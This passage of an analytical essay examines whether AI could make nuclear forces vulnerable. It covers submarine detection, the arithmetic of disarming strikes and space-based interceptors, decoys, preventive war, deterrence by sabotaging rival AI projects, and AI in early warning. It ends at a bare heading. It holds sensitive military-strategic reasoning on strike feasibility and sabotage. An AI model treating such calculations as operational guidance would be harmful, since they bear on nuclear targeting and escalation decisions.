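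A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect this distortion from about 1 km. Some people claim a range of 6 km for quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through the behaviour of atoms. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sixfold increase in range requires 216 times the sensitivity. Software can help distinguish a submarine from magnetic rocks, but decoys would easily fool a sensor that sensitive.

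Satellites would cover more ocean. A moving submarine leaves a wake that can spread to the surface, where radar may detect it, and image-recognition software could search the radar images for wakes. American and Soviet scientists worked hard on wake detection from the 1970s. The chance of detection drops sharply if the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are normally both slow and deep.

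Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, has attracted attention more recently because of Guanlan, a planned Chinese ocean-science mission whose designers described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at about 7,000 m a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a submarine 10 m wide. At one joule a pulse, roughly the minimum in a published simulation, that would require a 2-kilowatt laser, while laser weapons start at about 10 kilowatts. Any other object 10 m across would cause a false contact. Clouds, which cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would also interrupt the tracking, and AI can't recover light that they stopped from reaching the submarine.

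### Searching for months, or following from port

Unlike fixed sensors, attack submarines have to search for their targets. Stefanick imagines ten of them hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines under conditions that strongly favour the hunters. They know which area of 600,000 square km each target is in, detect everything within 10 km, never raise a false alarm and meet no opposition. Two hunters in each area, moving at 10 km/h, would cover all of it in 63 days. But the targets can move into water already searched, so it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given target. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

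The 6 dB gain would double the width of the strip that each hunter sweeps and halve these times. By the same formula, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise substantially, to about 45 per cent. But the hunters would still need two months, and they would have to keep following each submarine they found while searching for the others.

A navy can skip the search by waiting near a port and following each submarine out. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This tracking is the best evidence that missile submarines have not always been safe. It worked because American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones and could move faster without being heard. They needed that speed because passive sonar gives a direction but no reliable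 distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre around its target to locate it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

Underwater drones might take over the job of tracking missile submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* urges the American military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. China is developing large underwater drones. Testimony by Horowitz (2026) describes the Haishen 6000, a 25-foot prototype that can dive to 6,000 m, although some of its equipment, such as a sonar for finding aircraft black boxes, seems better suited to searching the seabed than to chasing submarines.

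Energy and communication are the main obstacles to following submarines with drones. According to a Chinese study, a large drone with an advanced hydrogen-oxygen power source could follow a submarine for about 12 days at 9.3 km/h, covering 2,780 km. At double that speed, it would last little more than a day. Nuclear submarines can stay out for months, so drones would have to work in relays, and nobody could know in advance where each handover would happen. If drones could call each other from 10 km away, covering 10 million square km of ocean would take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carried 10 km would probably also be loud enough for the submarine to hear. AI could let each drone act more independently, but the drone would still need a replacement close by.

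### The transparent-oceans dispute

Predictions that technology will expose submarines are decades old. *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, published by the Australian research institute ASPI, finds "transparent oceans anxiety" in Western writing of the 1970s and 1980s. Stupples, in an article republished by UK Defence Journal, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar.

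Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) made the most elaborate forecast of this kind in *Transparent Oceans?*, putting the probability of transparent oceans by the 2050s at 80 per cent. They listed the developments that matter, including batteries, underwater communication, ocean modelling, computing and new sensors, and gave each an even chance of advancing far enough. They then judged how strongly progress in one would drive progress in another, always choosing 75 or 90 per cent, and adjusted the odds using 16 publications. To combine all this, they used subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each estimate is.

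The team also tested what would happen if submarines became no better at hiding. The probability rose only to 88 per cent, so they concluded that better hiding would make little difference. When they instead left out favourable geography, which helps Western navies detect their opponents, the probability fell to 71 per cent.

These percentages mostly reflect the judgements fed into the model, which contains no detection ranges, noise levels or numbers of sensors. Two think-tank reports supply 13 of its 29 observations. The team took one paper on new sensors, about detecting sharks from DNA in seawater, to support a 90 per cent chance that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Bradbury and colleagues acknowledged the risk of "spurious quantification" and preferred words such as "likely". They also defined a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large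 objects, which is much easier than following every submarine.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concludes nearly the opposite, that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. He makes order-of-magnitude estimates of how much the technologies analysts mention most often could each add to detection. He finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today, and that space-based sensors and lidar would need implausibly large advances. Only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement, and unclassified results point to gradual progress.

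Sanchez's method is the better guide to the next few decades, because critics can check its estimates of things like laser power or signal loss and show which are wrong. It is less useful for the 2050s, because a survey of known technologies can't include those nobody has thought of yet. AI's rapid progress since 2020 supports Bradbury and colleagues' confidence in computing, but it gives much less support to their assumptions about batteries and underwater communication.

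Stefanick broadly agrees with Sanchez. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, because new sensors and drones will be easier to use for protecting submarines near home than for hunting them far away. All three assessments could prove wrong because of secrecy. In testimony on Chinese undersea warfare, Sarah Kirchberger (2023) warned that the gap between what public sources report and how submarines and sensors actually perform is "likely considerable".

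### Why some countries' submarines are more exposed

American missile submarines are the least vulnerable. The Ohio class is probably the quietest in the world, and the Columbia class that will replace it should be quieter still. They sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific, where their patrol area is so large that the navy doesn't need to commit other forces to guarding them.

Russian and Chinese submarines start from ports near American allies, whose sensors may detect them on the way out. Most therefore stay close to home in bastions, which are waters protected by ships, aircraft, mines and air defences. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is believed to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. A hunter has less water to search in a bastion but is much more likely to be found.

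Russia's newest missile submarines have nearly closed the gap in noise. US naval intelligence judged the Borei class only marginally noisier than the attack submarine Severodvinsk, which an American general described as "nearly on a par with ours". China is further behind. In 2009 the same American agency rated its Jin-class missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's older Akula attack submarines, although a Chinese source claimed they were as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), expect the next class, the Type 096, to be quieter but probably still noisier than its Russian and Western counterparts. (RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a British defence research institute.)

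Chinese submarines also have to pass through narrow exits to reach the open Pacific. One is the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa, which is about 250 km wide. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American and Japanese sensors could detect a submarine there. They found that a large seabed array would detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 km away and a fast one from 50 to 90 km, while an array towed behind a ship would detect the slow submarine from only 1 to 6 km. Covering the strait would take several arrays, far fewer than the thousands of sensors needed to cover an ocean, so better software could matter more here than almost anywhere else. According to Erickson (2025), Chinese officers want equipment that can destroy or disrupt enough of the American surveillance network to stop it working.

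China has less reason to take the risk with its submarines now that it has the JL-3 missile. RUSI puts the JL-3's range at more than 10,000 km, compared with about 7,000 km for the older JL-2. From the Bohai Sea, close to Beijing, the JL-3 could reach much of the American west coast.

Inside a bastion, an American attack submarine may find a missile submarine by chance, but a Chinese or Russian sensor may detect the attack submarine first. If detection by a sensor is three times as likely as finding the missile submarine in any given hour, the attack submarine has a 75 per cent chance of being detected first. The defender can raise that chance by adding sensors. If a missile submarine's crew suspects that another submarine is following, it can lead the follower past them.

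AI probably helps the defender more in these waters. Fixed sensors listen to the same stretch of sea for years, and the defender knows which of its own vessels were there and when, so it can build much better training data than a visiting navy can. Decoys also help the defender. Russia advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine. Generative AI could make false sounds more convincing, but Stefanick expects only a modest gain, because playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker already works fairly well.

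The United States also has fewer attack submarines than it did in the Cold War, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Sending ten after each country's missile submarines, as in Stefanick's example, would take 40 per cent of them. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would want the same submarines to sink an invasion fleet and protect its aircraft carriers.

### The 5 per cent claim

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Stephen Chen reported on the study in the South China Morning Post, in an article titled *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and helicopter-dropped sonar buoys with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness to build a live picture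 of the sea and decide where to search next.

The researchers tested the system only in computer simulations. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that it located the target in about 95 per cent of cases, even when the simulated submarine zigzagged or released decoys and drones. heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* adds that the system could also track the target, after which ships could attack. The 5 per cent survival rate seems to be the share of cases in which the system failed to find the submarine. That rate assumes that every submarine found is lost, although a real attacker would still have to hit it.

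The assumption about sensors is even bigger. Black and Kaushal point out that the simulation relied on several layers of linked active and passive sensors, and presumably on detailed recordings of the target's noise. China would need to have all of this in place beforehand, which is realistic mainly in waters it already controls or in narrow passages. They think the study supports the idea of a layered, AI-assisted defence, but they see no proof that China has built and tested the sensors and communication links it would need. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that a fully networked system was an interesting goal but currently seemed optimistic.

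China is working towards such a network. Asia Times describes a five-layer "Transparent Ocean" system of satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Chinese leaders have spoken of an "Undersea Great Wall". But he doesn't expect new sonar alone to make the oceans transparent, partly because American submarines are still the quietest in the world.

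The network would mostly threaten attack submarines. A Chinese think tank cited by Asia Times counted at least 11 American attack submarines and one ballistic missile submarine in the South China Sea in 2024. RUSI suggests that China wants to keep the attack submarines away partly because their long-range missiles could endanger its ability to retaliate. If the network worked as described, American missile submarines in the open ocean would be about as safe as before, and China's would be safer because fewer American attack submarines could get near them.

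## Would finding the weapons be enough to disarm a nuclear state?

An attacker that found every launcher and submarine would still have to destroy them all before any could fire. Strategists call such an attack a disarming strike, or a "splendid first strike". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could become capable of one by the mid-2030s. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) argues that AI probably won't make one possible. The two largely agree about the obstacles, and differ mainly over whether the victim could adapt as fast as the attacker could build the capability.

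### What has to work at the same time

The attacker has to destroy missile silos, which are at known locations but are so strong that only a near-direct hit will work. It has to destroy the mobile launchers and submarines within minutes of one another. It also has to defeat launch on warning, which means firing back as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. It may try to cut the links between the victim's leaders and their weapons, and it needs a way to intercept whatever the victim still launches.

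Solving one of these problems can make another harder. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which gives the victim time to fire back. Pimpale suggests attacking from submarines near the victim's coast instead. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, estimates that their missiles could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes on a low, flat path, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. But submarines gathering off an opponent's coast may themselves raise the alarm, as two Soviet ones did off the American East Coast in 1978.

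More accurate missiles create a similar conflict. Pimpale expects the average miss to shrink to a few metres, which would let very small warheads destroy silos. Deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks would make leaders more willing to attack. But small warheads work poorly against moving launchers, because blast radius shrinks with the cube root of the yield. The 100-kiloton warhead in Li's calculations destroys a launcher within 2.875 km, while a 0.1-kiloton warhead would reach about 290 m. A launcher moving at 40 km/h covers that distance in 26 seconds, so an attacker that wants to kill few civilians needs to know almost exactly where each launcher is.

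An attacker could target the command system instead of the weapons themselves, because weapons that receive no order may never fire. But some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are at least 700 m down in solid rock, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way to attack the command system. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said the attacker would need lasting access to the victim's networks, and the victim might discover this and interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network. He suggests a cyberattack might at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunts for launchers and submarines.

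Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire back if an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has had Perimeter, the rule-based system for passing on launch authority, so that it too could retaliate after such an attack.

### The odds of missing nothing

Suppose an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and on average five launchers survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

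Against five submarines, the same 95 per cent gives a 77 per cent chance of complete success. But a surviving submarine does far more damage than a surviving launcher. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

The attempts to destroy each launcher are unlikely to be independent, especially if the attacker relies on AI. When a single program identifies every launcher, one trick may fool it everywhere. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the program works, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with 99 per cent reliability, and a 10 per cent chance that the opponent has learned to fool it, in which case reliability drops to 59 per cent. The average success rate is still 95 per cent, but the range of likely outcomes is very different from what it would be if the attempts were independent.

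| How the attempts are linked | Chance that no launcher survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 5 |
| One program, with a 10% chance that the opponent can fool it | 33% | 1 if the program works, 41 if it doesn't |
| All succeed or fail together | 95% | 0 or 100 |

Linking the attempts makes both complete success and disaster more likely. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 1 per cent chance that more than ten launchers survive. With the single program, that chance is 10 per cent, and in that case about 41 would probably survive. The attacker's leaders couldn't find out beforehand whether the program worked, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's weapons would believe it and be certain enough to act.

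How many surviving weapons an attacker would tolerate is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed to limit damage, because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI matters well before it makes a perfect strike possible. But AI also revives the Cold War dilemma over missiles that might deter aggression but also tempt the other side to fire early.

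Past leaders have been cautious even when they had large advantages. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. It also did not attack in 1983, when, according to Pimpale, a secret government study found that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, under generous assumptions. By his account, the US Navy was also tracking almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time.

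### An attack out of the blue

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few of their submarines at sea. If 100 launchers sit in ten garrisons, the attacker has ten fixed targets instead of 100 moving ones. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each garrison and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of two submarines on patrol would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, provided the defender does not launch on warning.

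The submarine figure is very generous to the attacker, because searching the ocean takes so long. The defender can also easily reduce the attacker's odds by keeping ten of its launchers on patrol at all times. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance against each one, its chance of complete success falls to 49 per cent.

A surprise attack also requires secrecy, which is hard to keep while building satellites and interceptors on an enormous scale. Pimpale suggests a country could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, but he accepts that spies might expose the plan. The country could instead build openly and hope its opponent would give in without a fight, but the opponent would then have time to work on countermeasures.

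Winter-Levy points out that software can improve without rivals noticing. They would notice new sensors across the ocean, but they might miss a big improvement in how a country analyses the data it already collects. If AI improved very quickly, a state's nuclear weapons could be exposed for a time without that state knowing. But better analysis would only help an attacker find the weapons. The attacker would still need enough missiles close enough to hit them, and a way to stop any weapons that survived.

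### Stopping the missiles that get away

The current US missile defence would be useful only after an almost perfect first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for defence against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. If five launchers survive the strike and each fires one warhead, the United States can aim eight interceptors at each warhead and has about a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five, assuming failures are independent and there are no decoys. If 41 launchers survive, about 18 warheads get through. If one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, about 76 get through.

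Pimpale proposes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. The orbiting ones would attack missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning and before they release warheads and decoys. The idea of orbital interceptors dates to at least 1961, when the US Air Force set up a programme for them, and the Trump administration has revived it as part of its Golden Dome missile defence.

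A space-based missile defence needs a huge number of interceptors because they keep circling the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile is launched. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair calculate how many would be needed if North Korea launched four missiles whose engines burn out after 100 seconds, which is probably faster than it can manage today. If the defence takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 70 seconds to reach the missile before its engines burn out. At 4 km a second, it can travel 280 km in that time, so it covers an area of about 246,000 square km. The interceptors pass over a band of the Earth from 43 degrees north to 43 degrees south, an area of about 347 million square km. On average, about 1,400 interceptors must be in orbit for one to be within reach, and about 5,600 to deal with four missiles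 launched together.

By the same method, defending against missiles from China's densest silo field would take about 27,000 interceptors. The field has 110 silos and probably holds missiles that burn for about 190 seconds. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about 400 such missiles fired at once from such a field, if no interceptor missed. If China switched to missiles that burned for 100 seconds, the same number of interceptors could engage only about 85.

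Faster software could help a little. Cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 would raise the figure from 85 to about 120. But Stein and colleagues warn that 15 seconds would leave no one time to decide, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

Interceptors in low orbit would last about five years, so a fifth would need replacing every year. At $1.3 million each, which Stein and colleagues consider the extreme low end, 100,000 interceptors would cost $130 billion to build and then $26 billion a year to replace, before launch costs.

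### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale thinks AI could cut such costs by a factor of ten. He frames the contest as a cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to counter each extra weapon the other buys. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender.

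His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To cut total costs to a tenth, AI would also have to reduce production costs by 68 to 80 per cent.

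Pimpale argues that much of the cost of production comes from intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is spent on design and testing. AI could therefore conceivably cut costs tenfold, but only if it reduced them throughout the supply chain. Pimpale accepts that progress would eventually depend on how fast people could run physical experiments. The lagging country's costs might also fall, since he expects even Russia to use freely available AI models that are a few years behind.

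Attacking the interceptors might be much cheaper than building them. A 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended orbiting interceptors. If the interceptors cost a tenth as much, the advantage would still be four to one. Stein and colleagues caution that China's and Russia's actual anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more than those in the study. Opponents could also bypass missile defence with weapons such as Russia's Poseidon underwater vehicle.

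Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, and that it could respond to new countermeasures faster than its opponent could invent them. The estimate is most plausible for a strike against a small force that rarely leaves its bases. Against Russia or China, the attacker would have to stay ahead in several contests at once, and it could lose dozens of cities if it fell behind in any of them.

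### Does AI help the hider more?

Edward Geist argues that AI is a "fog of war machine", starting from the fact that countries can also use it to hide their weapons. Lonergan contrasts this with the more alarming view of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Software that searches for weapons depends on past observations, and the country hiding them controls much of what can be observed. That country could use AI to plan the movements of decoys so that they behaved like real launchers, or to feed false information into channels that enemy spies monitor. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that it could distort its own missile tests to mislead any software that learned from them.

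Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. The attacker's AI software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers, so the attacker targets 189 objects instead of 1,000. At the eight warheads per moving launcher that Li calculated, this takes about 1,500 warheads instead of 8,000. But the software still misses one launcher on average, and the chance that it misses none is only 37 per cent. The attacker can set it to miss fewer launchers, but it will then mistake more decoys for launchers, and the attack will need more warheads.

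A decoy that fools a camera may not fool radar or a heat sensor, and one that fools all three may cost almost as much as a launcher. It also needs a convincing pattern of guards, fuel lorries and radio messages. A country that leads in AI might learn to detect each new trick before its opponent could replace it. But many countermeasures are too simple for an AI lead to matter much. Netting over a road, for example, hides the vehicles under it however good the software is.

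Geist goes further and argues that some of the hunter's problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that even extremely advanced AI could not solve them in a reasonable time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but the number of possibilities does grow very quickly. If ten identical vehicles disappear under cloud and ten reappear, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them up, and with 20 vehicles there are more than two quintillion. Software usually handles this by discarding unlikely matches. The result is usually right, but a disarming strike needs greater reliability than that.

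Geist's argument is therefore stronger against a disarming strike than against damage limitation. A country can prevent a disarming strike just by creating enough doubt about a few of its launchers, but an attacker that only wants to reduce the number of warheads that hit it gains from every launcher it finds.

### What fear can do by itself

Countries may respond to the threat of a disarming strike even if nobody could carry one out. Suppose a government wants ten launchers to survive an attack. If it believes its rival could destroy 95 per cent of its launchers, it needs 200. If it comes to believe that AI has raised that share to 99 per cent, it needs 1,000. It can't observe the true share, so it has reason to plan for the worst, and its rival will see a fivefold build-up.

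Other responses may be cheaper but more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect frightened states to move their launchers faster and to let crews fire on their own authority, which would leave fewer radio messages for an enemy to intercept. Faster driving causes accidents, and delegated authority makes an unauthorised launch easier. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly worried about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

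*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes more extreme measures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work. A state could build a system that would fire its whole arsenal unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals to stop it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke would block sunlight and severely cool the climate. Missile defence could not stop this. Goldstein and Salib call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous, but think a government might adopt them if it feared domination enough.

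Pimpale agrees that these dangers would begin before anyone finished building the satellites and interceptors. He expects threatened countries to expand their arsenals, allow less time for decisions, and target their rivals' AI and chip industries. Hiding weapons better, with decoys and tunnels, is much safer than any of this because it makes a first strike harder without bringing anyone closer to launching.

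### Fighting before a rival pulls ahead

A country that expects AI to let a rival disarm it in a few years may consider attacking first. Political scientists call this preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its position to worsen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values its present security at 100 and domination by its rival at 0, and expects a war now to leave it with 60. If it thinks the rival's AI lead has a probability p of ending in domination, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − p), so war looks better once p is above 40 per cent. If the war would probably turn nuclear and leave the country with 10, p would have to exceed 90 per cent. The rival may have no plan to dominate anyone, but it can't easily prove that it would keep its promises once nobody could punish it for breaking them.

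Sabotage is an option between waiting and war. Suppose war is worth 60 and p, the risk of domination, is 50 per cent, so waiting is worth 50. Sabotaging the rival's AI project would cut p to 25 per cent, but with a 20 per cent chance of starting the war anyway. Sabotage is then worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 75 = 72, more than either waiting or war. But if the rival could credibly reduce p to 20 per cent, for example by accepting inspections, waiting would be worth 80 and sabotage would no longer make sense.

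It isn't clear that an AI lead would let a country dominate others. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to coerce either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think that if nuclear deterrence holds, a country that loses the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose influence elsewhere, because the winner would fight and win more wars in third countries.

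Supporters of racing to AGI often see it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a version in which two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases the risk of preventive war and of losing control of the AI, and that winning may not bring complete dominance. If these drawbacks reduce the lone racer's score below 3, each state does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

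### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If every government knows this, none should expect a rush for dominance to succeed. States would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes on data centres. This gradual escalation would give the target several chances to stop.

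The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but the method is closer to denial than to punishment. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think the threat is practical because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and most AI companies have poor security.

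Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that automation advances gradually, so a rival could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Spies would also have to judge abilities that even the developers find hard to predict, and by the time fully automated research was under way, it might be too late to act. Abecassis also sees a circular problem, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they don't know when to carry out the threat.

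Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. As a last resort, they add, small early attacks would show a rival that it had gone too far. This is a reasonable defence of vague red lines, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting when one has been crossed. A power cut is obvious, but a change in how a company does research may not be, and a government that misread such a change could attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that danger.

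Better monitoring of AI chips might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to the chips that could prove how their owners had used them. Inspectors would check the factories and take apart a random sample of chips. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Rivals would first have to agree on a design that neither could secretly break.

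Another dispute is whether sabotage would do enough damage. Abecassis expects it to delay AI projects but not stop them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects, but he has never seen this halt development.

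Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, and a state that refuses risks losing only the same thing. If sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, a state that refuses has a 40 per cent chance of keeping its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its defiance would justify tougher measures. But tougher measures mean deterrence by punishment, which carries a higher risk of war. A better answer would be to offer the state something in return. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

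Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to observe than research progress, though restricting them would also delay useful AI. Lonergan is generally sceptical about deterring AI development but agrees that threats to chips, data centres and their energy supply might influence a rival.

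Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three parts, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and raising each to 80 per cent would roughly double the result. The first estimate depends partly on whether China expects its nuclear forces to survive whatever American AI can do. If so, China has less to fear from losing the race, and less reason to risk war by attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

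## Does AI in warning and decision support make a mistaken nuclear war more likely?

If a state relies on launch on warning, a false alarm can start a nuclear war. AI could help sort satellite and radar data, estimate how likely an alarm is to be real, and suggest responses to leaders. That might make false alarms rarer, but it might also make people more willing to believe those that still occur.

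### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), he doubted the alarm because it showed suspiciously few missiles and the warning radars had not detected any.

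Oko was partly automated but did not use machine learning, so the case can't show how often a learning system would fail. But it shows the value of knowledge that isn't in the sensor data, because Petrov had an idea of what an American attack would look like and the warning didn't fit it. Programmers could build some of his reasoning into software, for example by lowering the estimated chance of an attack when the radars detect nothing. A rule that dismissed small attacks would be dangerous, though, because an enemy who knew about it could open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

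Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That is hard to know, since his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to fire. One officer's doubt also doesn't show what most officers would do.

### What better software could do

Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch. A missile takes half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so if AI saved three of those 15 minutes, leaders would have three more to question the alarm. Horowitz argues that extra time favours slow, deliberate reasoning over snap judgement, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The saving would not help against a missile that arrives from a nearby submarine in ten minutes.

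Faster warning can also create a new danger. A country whose warning process is too slow for launch on warning has to wait for the explosions before it retaliates, so a false alarm can't lead it to fire. If AI makes the process fast enough, the country can launch before the missiles land, which means it could also launch in response to a false alarm.

People make errors when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and software can monitor a screen all night without fatigue. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that AI could help to verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. But Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

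Horowitz doubts that armed forces would entrust early warning to unreliable software, because they want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. This is probably a fair account of what armed forces want, but they don't always achieve it. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses Oko as an example of the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

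### The arithmetic of rare attacks

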